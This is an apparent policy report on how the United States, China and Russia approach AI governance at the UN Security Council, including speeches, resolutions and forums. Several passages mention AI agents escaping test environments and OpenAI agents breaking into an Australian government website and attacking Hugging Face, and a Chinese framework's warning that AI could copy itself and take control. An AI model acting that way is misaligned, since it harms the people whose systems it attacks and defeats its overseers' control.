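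The informal expert group that Latvia and Greece set up on 23 October offers some continuity, though the idea for it predates the French meeting. Latvia's ambassador said she expected new technologies to stay on the Council's agenda, according to Yeni Şafak. Barrot went further in his October article, calling the meeting the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible. He may be right about the wider effort, but no known outcome of the meeting obliges later Council presidents to return to the subject.

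All four briefers had asked for some form of incident reporting, but it advanced faster outside the Council. Before the Council met, the United States and China had been discussing a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, and they reached a narrow deal during the week of the meeting.

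## The United States: from shared norms to rejecting global governance

American officials have spoken at all four of the Security Council's formal meetings on AI, twice under Joe Biden and twice under Donald Trump. The UN's verbatim records of the *9381st meeting* (2023) and the *9821st meeting* (2024) contain the full Biden-era statements. The main points of the Trump-era statements are in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

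| Meeting and speaker | Dangers raised | What states should do | The Council's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Jeffrey DeLaurentis, diplomat | Disinformation, bias, cyberattacks, human rights abuses | Endorse a declaration on responsible military AI; refrain from using AI to censor or repress | Keep discussing when and how to act on misuse |
| December 2024: Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Cyberattacks, surveillance, manipulation of opinion, malfunctioning weapons | Uphold security standards; condemn malicious use | Help to "set, update and eventually enforce" norms |
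| September 2025: Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | International control of AI; he dismissed existential risks | Keep control of AI away from international bodies | None in governing AI |
| September 2026: Kratsios again | Software weaknesses and harmful uses, which he said the US was already addressing | Legislate for their own people; build domestic capacity | Dialogue only |

### What the Biden administration offered

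DeLaurentis mostly described what the United States was doing at home. Biden had met the leading AI companies that May, and a government standards institute had published voluntary guidelines for managing AI's risks. He argued that Council members already had experience with dual-use technology. He welcomed more discussion of how to respond when governments or armed groups misuse AI, which left room for Council action against them.

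Blinken went further, saying that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and would have to do the same for AI to keep its responsibility for the greatest threats to peace. By then he could also point to safety commitments from American companies, which the G7 group of rich democracies had turned into a code of conduct for developers everywhere, and to guidelines for military AI backed by nearly 60 governments. In November 2024 the United States had launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose researchers were working on shared benchmarks for testing AI systems.

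Most of this was voluntary. The main exception was a treaty on protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI, which the United States had signed with the European Union and nine other countries. Blinken did not propose an international regulator or explain how the Council might enforce a norm on AI. He also left office a month later, so he risked little by using the word "enforce". Even so, enforcing norms is the largest role for the Council in any of the four American statements.

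Neither man raised loss of control. Blinken came closest when he warned that a malfunctioning algorithm in a weapon could start a conflict. Yann LeCun of Meta, one of the two scientists the United States had invited, told members there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected even superintelligent systems to stay under human control. So the United States did not press the Council to address loss of control, even when it was most willing to give the Council a role.

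### The break in 2025

Nine months after Blinken's speech, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, interpreted his speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI.

Kratsios repeated the line in February 2026 at a summit of governments and companies in New Delhi and remarked that the administration had said it many times, AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the previous year's summit in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, unveiled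 a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Blinken had treated other governments as partners in writing norms, while Kratsios spoke to them more as adopters of American technology. In New Delhi he told a session on American AI exports that no country could realistically supply all its own AI, and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". António Guterres had argued the day before that a handful of countries and a few billionaires must not decide AI's future. Kratsios's version of sovereignty does little to address that worry for governments that depend on American suppliers, because Washington can restrict foreign access to American models.

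Kratsios had a fair complaint about the Biden administration, which talked about shared norms while rationing access to the technology. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him describing a Biden-era export rule, which Trump repealed, that put partners such as India in a "second tier".

The two administrations were closer in practice than in their speeches. Both relied on voluntary commitments by companies and on national governments to carry out whatever states agreed, and neither wanted an international regulator. In 2024 there was no American draft for binding Council limits on frontier AI. The change from Biden to Trump matters more for weaker texts, such as a presidential statement in favour of international norms for AI. The United States might well have joined one under Biden, but it is hard to see how it could under Trump.

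The other permanent members have seen an American offer to the Council quickly disappear with a change of president. This also gives them reason to doubt whether a political promise alone could bind the United States to a limit on AI.

### Trump's speech to the General Assembly

Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before France's meeting on loss of control. He announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He said he hoped other countries would follow.

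The new name could cause confusion in the Council. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which is what Yi Zeng meant when he warned the Council about it in 2023. Trump mostly used it as a better-sounding name for AI in general, although TRT Haber's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* also reported him saying that the age of AI was gradually becoming an age of super intelligence. So when American officials reject control of superintelligence, they are rejecting control of AI in general, not just of a future system.

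Trump described AI development as a race with China that the United States was leading "by a lot", and said whoever won superintelligence would win. He ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all" and promised not to stifle its growth. But MeriTalk reported that he also said the government would monitor AI and use existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

Much of the American case against international limits depends on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. If Trump is right that the winner takes nearly everything, limiting American companies would seem to help China. But winning would provide little protection if Bengio is right about loss of control, because the winner could lose control of its own system. The summer's break-ins make it harder to dismiss the warnings altogether.

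### The argument against global governance in 2026

The next day Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme for controlling superintelligence. Put together from press reports, his argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The United States leads in frontier AI and is already acting to keep it safe. It has worked with companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses, and clarified how existing law covers harmful uses.
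2. Rapid progress is no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures.
3. Laws should come from people's own representatives. Americans will legislate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their people.
4. Countries will benefit most from an open, cooperative ecosystem built on "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity", in the words quoted in News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). They should also make their own arrangements for understanding the technology, according to TRT Haber.
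5. International talks are welcome, in the Council and elsewhere, so long as they do not "drift towards global governance".

His offer at the same meeting to share best practices fits the last point, because governments can share what they learn without giving anyone authority over them. He also favoured "permissionless innovation", under which a company doesn't need approval before it builds something. This is nearly the opposite of the licensing Bengio had asked for.

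The first point is a modest change from 2025, when Kratsios mainly attacked international control and dismissed existential risks. A year later, after the break-ins, he cited safety work with the companies as evidence that new global structures were unnecessary.

The second point, about the pace of progress, doesn't address the summer's break-ins, which had led France to call the meeting. The point itself is true, because speed alone doesn't make a technology dangerous.

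The third point is strong, because American voters can remove the officials who regulate OpenAI but not the governments of the other fourteen Council members. But the principle works only while a model's effects stay in its home country. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, it affected people who have no vote in the United States. Australia can punish a break-in under its own law, but it can't inspect an American company's test environment to prevent another.

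The fourth point has a similar gap. A country can train its own experts, which would help with models already on sale, but those experts would still need access from the developer to examine an unreleased model.

### Uncertainty and joint testing

Another defence of the American position is that frontier AI is still poorly understood. If governments cannot yet say which capabilities are dangerous, an international body could write the wrong rules and find them very hard to change. Jack Clark of Anthropic raised a similar concern with the Council in 2023, when he said that any failed approach to regulation would begin with grand policy ideas unsupported by effective measurements.

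Clark, however, concluded from it that governments should learn to test AI systems, because developers were like people building engines without understanding combustion. Until governments learned to do this, companies would know more than the officials who were supposed to hold them to account.

Bengio made a similar case at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025. According to the Council's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that the future of frontier AI is uncertain and that governments need to prepare for all plausible scenarios, including unlikely ones. He also wanted research on ways to verify agreements, since countries may not trust each other.

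Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid fixed limits, but also to collect information. Governments don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous a model is to test it jointly, because the tests are how they would find out. They don't need that agreement to share incident reports either. If one company's agents find a way out of a test environment, another company's may find it too, so a warning is more useful when it reaches other countries quickly.

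The American reply, pieced together from Kratsios's speeches, is that this work can happen without an international authority. The government already tests models with the companies and can share what it learns. An international system would add what Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi, called "bureaucracies and centralised control". It might also grow, with shared tests leading to shared standards and then to pressure to enforce them.

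The worry about growth is plausible, because people who want tests often want oversight too. Clark presented testing as the start of any sensible regulation, and Bengio wanted verification so that countries could make agreements. Xinhua reported that in a November 2026 speech Guterres asked for both common methods of evaluating frontier risks and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

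The worry about global control is least justified at the UN, where the United States could veto any Security Council resolution that made shared testing mandatory and the General Assembly could only recommend it. Customers or courts could still press American companies to meet agreed standards, and an administration might reasonably dislike that, but such pressure falls far short of global control. The United States had itself begun work on shared tests in 2024, through the network of safety institutes, without accepting an international regulator.

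The remaining claim is that national testing is enough. For other countries, that depends on whether Washington tells them what it finds, including when the findings embarrass an American company. Joint testing and agreed reporting would make them less dependent on Washington's choice. In his reported remarks, Kratsios does least to answer this part of the counter-argument.

### After the September meeting

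The United States accepted a form of incident reporting that same week, in its narrow deal with China. This suggests that it objects less to reporting than to an international body running it. China, by contrast, was open to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Reports of the Council's debate on 24 November give no sign that the United States softened its position, although Guterres called for holding AI companies accountable, as governments do with makers of aircraft and medicines. This is weak evidence about American thinking, because the debate covered technology and conflict in general and no one had to take a new position on frontier models.

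### What this leaves for the Council

As long as this position holds, the Council can't create an international regulator for AI, order limits on training or require American companies to admit foreign inspectors, because the United States would have strong reasons to veto such a resolution. It could also block a presidential statement that merely endorsed global governance of AI, though it might abstain on a mild resolution.

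The US position leaves more room for Council action on misuse of AI than on loss of control. Kratsios accepted that governments should act against harmful uses of AI, and a Council text asking each state to do so under its own laws would be consistent with his argument. The United States also voted for the October 2026 resolution on children and digital technologies. A text on terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons could follow the same pattern, with the Council urging action and each government deciding what to require of its companies.

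The US position leaves room for cooperation on loss of control through briefings, private exchanges about incidents and voluntary sharing of test methods. It would also allow the United States to reach an agreement with another government and bring it to the Council later, provided the Council gained no authority over American developers.

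## China: the United Nations as the main channel

China wants much of what Kratsios rejects. In every speech at the Council's AI meetings since 2023, China has said the United Nations should lead in governing AI. But it has asked much less of the Security Council itself than its support for the UN might suggest.

Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, spoke in July 2023. His successor, Fu Cong, spoke in December 2024 and again in September and November 2026. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke in September 2025. The 2023 and 2024 speeches appear in full in the UN Security Council's verbatim records, both titled *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023, 2024). Ma's speech is in an unofficial automatic transcript from the Council. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarised the two 2026 speeches, and its summaries may leave things out.

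### Human control and emergencies

Zhang made the best-known Chinese remark on the subject when he said AI should not become a "wild horse", in the wording of the UN's record. Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* used a different translation. He wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could press a pause button at critical moments. He also called for testing throughout an AI system's life, and told leading companies not to develop or use risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

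In the full record, China comes closer to discussing loss of control than it does in the UN's summary of the meeting, but Zhang didn't say who would press the stop button or whose systems it would stop. He singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a significant threat to international peace.

Fu sounded more relaxed in December 2024. He wanted AI to be safe and under control, but he also told members not to let fear paralyse progress. In September 2025, Ma said that AI must remain under human control and immediately turned to weapons that operate without human intervention. Even at France's meeting on loss of control a year later, Fu insisted on human control only over military decisions, according to Xinhua. That November, Xinhua reported, he said more generally that AI must always stay under human control, and he mentioned this together with risks inside AI systems.

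In both 2026 speeches Fu distinguished risks that arise within AI systems from risks that derive from them. An agent that leaves its test environment would be an example of the first, and a flood of convincing false news would be an example of the second. In September he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with both. Zhang had already called for warning and response mechanisms in 2023, so the idea predates the summer's break-ins.

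Emergency response could matter a good deal for loss of control, because a company whose agents are spreading through servers in another country may need that country's help within hours. Fu is not reported to have said who would issue an alert or who would have to respond. But China and the United States are closest to agreement on emergency response, as they showed that same week with a narrow deal on reporting incidents.

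### Access and export controls

China presents access to AI as a matter of fairness. Fu said in 2024 that the technology was not a cake for a small group to divide, and in September 2026 that it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. China also sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity and founded a Group of Friends, an informal grouping of UN members, to promote it. Ma promised developing countries 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy.

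China's complaint about exclusive groupings is sharper. In 2023 Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony through small clubs and of obstructing other countries' development. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* quoted him in the singular. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so either wording clearly referred to it. Ma objected to "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies.

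Fu turned the complaint into an argument about safety in September 2026. It ran roughly like this:

1. Some countries form exclusive technology groups and press others to choose sides.
2. Technical standards then split, and systems stop working with one another.
3. This creates hidden dangers for everyone's security.

According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), Fu Cong also said such groups served attempts by individual great powers to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony", a phrase Xinhua left out.

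The argument has some force, because two countries that test models in incompatible ways will struggle to interpret each other's warnings. But governments can share test methods while refusing to sell chips, so the second step doesn't follow from export controls alone. An American official could also reply that controls limit the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. Fu isn't reported to have answered that point.

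He added that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. Kratsios had been urging the same governments to buy American AI. Both men talk about sovereignty in terms that would benefit their own countries' suppliers.

China's support for wide access is also in tension with its wish for control. Fu encouraged open-source AI in September 2026. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Zhang's pause button would have little effect on those copies, and China has not yet explained to the Council how it would reconcile the two aims.

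### Backing the UN and backing the Council

| Speech | Role for the UN | Role for the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Zhang | "Central coordinating role" in developing guiding principles | Could study AI's effects in conflicts and add to the UN's tools for peace |
| December 2024, Fu | "Main channel" for governance; coordinate major questions of development and security | None named |
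| September 2025, Ma | Central role in governance | "Indispensable"; explore AI in peacekeeping; promote a joint response to misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| September 2026, Fu | Main channel | None reported |
| November 2026, Fu | Main channel for governing technology in general | None reported |

Ma called the Council's role in advancing AI governance and managing "non-traditional security risks" "indispensable", the strongest support China has given the Council on this subject. "Non-traditional security risks" is a Chinese diplomatic term for dangers other than war between states, which could in principle include loss of control. But when he described what the Council should do, he mentioned peacekeeping, peacebuilding and misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. He proposed no limits on developers and no enforcement. For governance itself, he pointed to the General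 Assembly's new scientific panel and global dialogue.

China's stated reason for preferring the UN also doesn't apply to the Security Council. Fu called the UN the most universal and representative organisation of governments, which is true of the General Assembly but not of the Council. A government could sincerely want the UN to write the rules for AI without wanting the Council to impose them.

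China has still treated AI as partly the Council's business. In 2023 Zhang took credit for first bringing technologies such as AI to the Council's attention, at the informal meeting of 2021. At the same 2023 meeting, Brazil called the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion and warned against treating AI too much as a security matter. As far as the records and reports show, China has not made that objection in any of the five speeches, so its vote on a resolution would probably depend mostly on the contents.

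A text on keeping AI away from terrorists would fit what Ma asked for. China could probably accept one that encouraged governments to warn each other about AI accidents, since Fu has called for such cooperation. A resolution that sent inspectors into Chinese companies would be much harder for China to accept. Zhang wanted each country to have room for a governance system suited to its own conditions, and in November Fu opposed using technological superiority to interfere in other countries' affairs. China could cite either remark to refuse inspections, though neither rules them out.

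Fu said in 2024 that a handful of countries should not determine global AI governance, and an agreement among the five permanent members would have the more basic problem of conflicting with that position. China could get round this by asking the General Assembly to endorse the agreement, or by describing the five as doing preparatory work for other countries. Its talks with Washington suggest that it doesn't regard every small format as an exclusive club. But unless the agreement gave developing countries something they wanted, China would be defending the kind of exclusive arrangement it has long criticized.

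France disagrees less with China over the forum than the United States does. Xinhua reported that the common UN rules Barrot called for in September would come with a global mechanism for governing AI. France and China could still disagree about the content of the rules.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an organisation of its own. Ma told the Council in September 2025 that China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. A year later, Fu said that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai on China's initiative as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI.

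China had raised the idea earlier. In a February 2023 paper on the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme for international security, the Chinese government offered to promote an international mechanism on AI security that all countries could join. Fu similarly described the Shanghai organisation as an open platform and invited more governments to join.

Fu reportedly said nothing about giving the organisation power to inspect companies, set binding limits or punish violations. Such an organisation has only the powers its members agree to give it, and states that do not join have no obligations to it. Security Council decisions, by contrast, can bind all UN members.

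The Shanghai organisation is compatible with China's support for the UN if the two bodies do different jobs. The General Assembly could agree on general principles while officials in Shanghai arranged training, access to models and common technical standards for the countries that wanted them. The two would compete if the organisation's members settled standards first and then presented them at the UN as the view of the developing world. Open membership partly answers the charge that China has built a club, but a host country that proposed an organisation usually has more influence over it than a country that joins later.

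US membership matters most for catastrophic risk, because the companies behind the summer's known incidents are in the United States. The US administration rejects global governance even at the UN, so it has little reason to accept it from an organisation in Shanghai. Without the United States, the organisation could help its members prepare for an accident and perhaps persuade Chinese developers to adopt common safeguards, but it would have no power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

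### Self-interest and conviction

The General Assembly can only recommend, so making the UN the main channel puts no binding limit on Chinese companies, and a sceptic would say that China's position commits it to little. The position does win China support from other countries. At the September 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister praised the Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity as a landmark achievement. In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told the Group of Friends that global governance of AI had to keep pace with the times and presented the group as a response to that need.

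A sceptic would point out that China's complaints about technology barriers have been more concrete than its proposals on safety, and that removing American export controls would help Chinese developers directly. China also keeps insisting on consensus, which Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called an urgent need in 2025 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). Consensus among 193 governments is slow, and it lets any large country hold up a rule it dislikes.

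All of this shows that the position serves China's interests, but not that the grievance is invented. At the November 2026 debate, India's ambassador made a similar complaint about the denial of technology, ETV Bharat reported, although India is a rival of China and does not usually repeat its arguments.

China's domestic rules are better evidence of its sincerity, because they constrain its own companies. Fu listed a national AI plan from 2017 that recognised the technology's dangers, an ethics code from 2021 and rules on generative AI from 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic cited the 2023 rules to the Council as one of several national policies that relied on testing and evaluating AI systems. But those rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Testing chatbots for political content shows that the government will restrain its developers, but not that it is worried about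 catastrophe.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2024 edition warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The 2025 edition separated risks within the technology from risks derived from its use, and Fu used nearly the same terms in the Council a year later. His language therefore seems to have come from work that Chinese specialists were doing for a domestic audience.

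Version 3.0 could be partly for show, since it appeared in the same month as France's meeting. The series as a whole is harder to dismiss because it began almost two years before the summer's break-ins made loss of control a subject for foreign ministers. But it is only guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law unless regulators turn the advice into a requirement.

China's concern about AI risk is plausibly sincere, but self-interest explains much of its choice of forum and its attacks on export controls. A Chinese official can believe both that AI might escape control and that American chip restrictions are unfair. For other governments, the more useful test is whether China would accept a limit that they could check. Zhang wanted testing throughout a system's life and Fu wanted risk assessment, but neither they nor Ma offered to let foreigners examine Chinese models. The United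 States hasn't offered to let China examine American models either.

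## Russia: objections to the Council as a venue

Russia has told the Security Council at all four of its formal meetings on AI that the Council is the wrong place to discuss the subject. China accepts a role for the Council, but both countries want the UN to coordinate work on AI. Russia has asked other members not to confuse its view of the Council with its view of the UN as a whole.

### The objection from 2023 to 2025

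Dmitry Polyanskiy, who spoke for Russia in July 2023, mainly argued that it was too early for the Council to take up AI. According to the UN's record of the meeting, he said Britain's concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, and he called attempts to connect the two in general "somewhat artificial". He said experts first had to work out what the risks were and how large, which he thought would probably take years.

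Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. He told members that the system agreed with him, although its answer listed three threats: cyberweapons, weapons that use force without a human decision, and disinformation.

In December 2024 Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's UN ambassador, argued that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to confine it to the Council's fifteen members. He pointed out that governments had outlined the UN's new AI institutions at a summit that September and had left the Council out, according to the UN's record. He also accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. The American-sponsored General Assembly resolution on AI referred to a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, yet eight days before he spoke the United States had blacklisted four Russian technology companies, including the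 facial recognition company NtechLab.

Polyanskiy spoke again in September 2025. According to the Council's automatic transcript, he found it hard to see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate, and he complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among its members.

In the same speech he warned that a race between geopolitical rivals to develop a technology nobody fully understands or controls could threaten humanity's existence, as an arms race could. TASS, the Russian state news agency, led its report with this remark. It was a starker warning than either China or the United States gave that day. It also badly weakens his first objection, because it is hard to argue that an AI race as dangerous as an arms race has nothing to do with peace and security. In November 2026, António Guterres listed an "uncontrolled race" over AI among three main risks to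 peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

### Repkin's speech of September 2026

Alexander Repkin, a deputy to Nebenzia, spoke for Russia at France's meeting on loss of control. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI, in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), reported his speech at length. His case against the Council went roughly like this:

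1. Western states predominate in the Council, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for anyone to hear them properly.
2. Western states want to entrench their lead in AI.
3. They are therefore likely to use the Council to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, at the expense of bodies that all states can join. They already hold closed summits on military AI and leave out most developing countries.
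4. AI is complex in both its civilian and its military uses, so specialised forums should deal with it.

Polyanskiy had said much of this a year earlier in nearly the same words. RAPSI's account of Repkin's speech doesn't mention the summer's break-ins. The only visible change is that RAPSI doesn't report Repkin repeating the objection about the Council's mandate. He reportedly acknowledged that the subject was topical, and he concentrated on who takes part in the discussions.

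Repkin also said France's concept note looked at AI only in terms of risk, which he thought counterproductive. He listed reliability, safety and speed among AI's advantages. He accepted that AI carries risks and said human control was the main way to reduce them, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. His examples of control were making systems more dependable, reducing the types of target, limiting how long, where and on what scale a system operates, and being able to step in and switch it off in time.

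That list is mostly meant for weapons. Some of it also applies to frontier models, since a company can limit how long an agent runs and make sure staff can stop it. But "fewer types of target" does not apply to an agent that was never meant to attack anyone, and Repkin is not reported to have said what a government should do when a company's agents have already escaped.

Russia had no objection in principle to a dialogue among many states on AI, including its effects on peace and security, so long as the dialogue was inclusive, worked by consensus and took place between governments. Its representative wanted the dialogue to pay particular attention to fair access for poorer countries. Limiting it to governments could be a problem for frontier AI, because companies hold most of the information about their models.

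### What the preferred forums can decide

One of the two forums Repkin named was the UN's Global Mechanism on information security, where he wanted states to discuss cyberattacks carried out with AI. The Mechanism replaced a General Assembly working group that ran from 2021 to 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, described the group as the central global platform on information security in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025). Every UN member can take part in the Mechanism on equal terms. It works by consensus under the General Assembly, so it can recommend how states should behave but can't oblige them to comply.

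For military AI, Repkin pointed to the group of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which works under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons and also decides by consensus. The group can recommend rules, but the treaty's members would have to adopt them, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

In early September 2026 the Geneva group agreed on a report containing a working definition of autonomous weapons, common understandings of how international law applies to them, and parameters for human control. Repkin presented the report as proof that the forum was effective and said it would be unwise to undermine that progress.

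Russia's earlier speeches make this argument less convincing. In 2024 and 2025 its diplomats acknowledged that the experts had not even agreed on terminology, and concluded that it was premature to move the discussion to the Council. Once the experts had a definition, Russia concluded that the Council should not interfere with their successful work. Since Russia opposed a Council role both before and after this progress, the state of the work in Geneva probably doesn't determine its position.

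A larger problem is that neither forum is designed to deal with loss of control. The Global Mechanism could discuss an AI agent's break-in at a government website as a cyber incident, but it focuses on how states behave, and no state is known to have ordered the break-in. The Geneva group covers weapons. The General Assembly's scientific panel and global dialogue, both of which Polyanskiy welcomed in 2025, are better suited to the subject, but neither can impose rules. If the Council followed Russia's advice completely, no UN body dealing with loss of control could make binding decisions. That outcome is defensible, and the United States probably would defend it, but it is quite different from handing the problem to better-qualified specialists.

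### Who could impose what on whom

Russia's veto undermines the claim that Western states could use the Council to impose their approach. No other forum open to Russia gives it as much legal protection against an unwelcome decision. Even without any veto, Western states would need support from other members, because a resolution needs nine votes and only six of the Council's fifteen members belonged to NATO in 2026.

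A weaker version of the claim, in which "impose" means setting the agenda, holds up better. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France called the four AI meetings, wrote the questions and chose the briefers. Russia's veto does not prevent this, but Russia can do the same when it holds the Council presidency. It held the presidency in October 2025, the month after South Korea's debate, and did not call a meeting on AI.

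The complaint about seats also applies to everything else the Council does. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, raised it about the Council in general in July 2024, when he called for more seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to Africanews' *Sergey Lavrov calls for Security Council reform and criticizes Western dominance* (2024). He did not suggest that the Council stop its work until its membership changed. Russia defends the Council's primacy on war and sanctions, which its own vetoes there depend on. If having too few African seats disqualifies the Council from discussing AI, it should also disqualify the Council from deciding on wars in Africa, which Russia does not claim.

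Africa and Latin America are under-represented on the Council. Neither has a permanent seat, although Africa alone has 54 UN members. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Other governments have reached conclusions close to Russia's. Ghana told the Council in 2023 that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider UN membership had an equal stake, and Brazil took a similar view.

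But many of the governments Russia says it speaks up for want the Council involved. At the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone complained that a few countries and companies controlled AI, but also said the Council had a critical role in its responsible use. Somalia wanted the Council to champion guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations and to support regular monitoring of new threats. Guyana said the Council had a responsibility to ensure responsible use, and Fiji wanted it to consider how the world should govern AI in peace and security.

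Switzerland had already said in 2024 that countries at the forefront of AI sit on the Council and therefore have a special responsibility. This argument fits the United States and China well, but it fits Russia less well because Russia has no frontier model of its own. A forum open to everyone is fairer, but it would still need the US and Chinese governments in order to restrain the companies that build the most capable systems.

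### Military AI and the draft in the General Assembly

In October 2026, at Greece's debate on technology and maritime security, Nebenzia addressed the rules for military AI rather than the forum. He said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, already applies fully to military AI, and that Russia saw no convincing grounds for further preventive limits or bans, according to a TASS report carried by the news site Mosregtoday. He added that technology becomes a threat only in the wrong hands.

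This is a reasonable description of misuse, but it leaves out loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a terrorist or a hostile government directing them. In another statement, probably from Latvia's debate in November, Nebenzia said that new technologies do not cause conflicts by themselves and should not replace people's critical judgement of the results (Russia's Channel Five, *Нейросети могут убивать*). That is sensible advice for an officer using AI to choose targets, but it doesn't address systems that act without human approval.

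Russia also took a draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every UN member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft. The committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

According to CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the draft has 13 points. It describes AI as a technology for everyone and for good, and calls for wider access for developing countries, no monopoly by a few companies and states, and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology and supporting development. Dmitry Chumakov, another of Nebenzia's deputies, said they were using excuses to put off important decisions.

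The draft expressly excludes military uses, although Channel Five presented it as a resolution on the dangers of military AI. CNews reported nothing in it about loss of control or limits on frontier models. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The same states vote there as in the committee, so a very different result would be surprising.

The vote is hard to reconcile with Repkin's statement to the Council two months earlier that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus. Russia's own text passed despite 57 objections, and more states opposed it or abstained than supported it. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 were adopted without a vote. That same year, 165 states in another Assembly committee supported a draft on military AI from South Korea and the Netherlands, whose military AI summits Russia describes as exclusive. Russia could fairly reply that majority votes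 are normal in the Assembly and that its recommendations are not binding. But in this case a forum open to all states did not produce the agreement that Russia says such forums are meant to reach.

### The forum and the rules

Russia has mostly opposed limits on AI outside the Council too, which suggests that it objects to more than the venue. In 2023 Polyanskiy opposed any supranational body to oversee AI and rejected rules that reach across borders. He cited as an example a non-binding Russian code of ethics for AI companies. Nebenzia opposed new limits on military AI in 2026, and the draft in the Second Committee is about access. Kratsios could agree with much of this, except the demand to share technology.

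Russia supports some rules on AI. It wants governments to lead in regulating AI at home, has called for universal agreements between states, and praised the Geneva report, which includes parameters for human control. But it has consistently resisted rules that an outside body could enforce against it, and the forums it prefers can't make such rules without its consent.

Russia's objection to the Council isn't absolute. Russia consented to the 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments and voted for the 2026 resolution on children and digital technologies, both mild texts. A text on keeping AI away from terrorists would also fit Nebenzia's point about AI falling into the wrong hands.

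Russia opposes both using the Council as a general forum for AI and binding international oversight in any forum, and the second objection seems likely to last longer. Adding African, Asian and Latin American seats to the Council would address the complaint about its membership, but nothing in Russia's statements suggests that it would then accept inspectors or enforceable limits. Its position on limits for frontier models is harder to predict because its diplomats have said so little about them.

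## Britain and France: Council presidencies and AI summits

Russia complains that Western states set the Council's agenda on AI and then hold exclusive summits elsewhere. Britain and France have done more of both than the other permanent members. Although France has Mistral, neither country has a home-owned company that rivals OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither could do much about catastrophic risk by regulating its own developers. But they can bring together other governments and the leading AI companies.

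A Council president chooses the theme, the questions and the outside speakers, but not the other fourteen members, any of whom can block a presidential statement. A summit host chooses the guests too. If a government dislikes the final text, it can decline to sign, and the others can still publish it. This makes a summit declaration easier to complete, but the governments whose restraint matters most can stay out of it.

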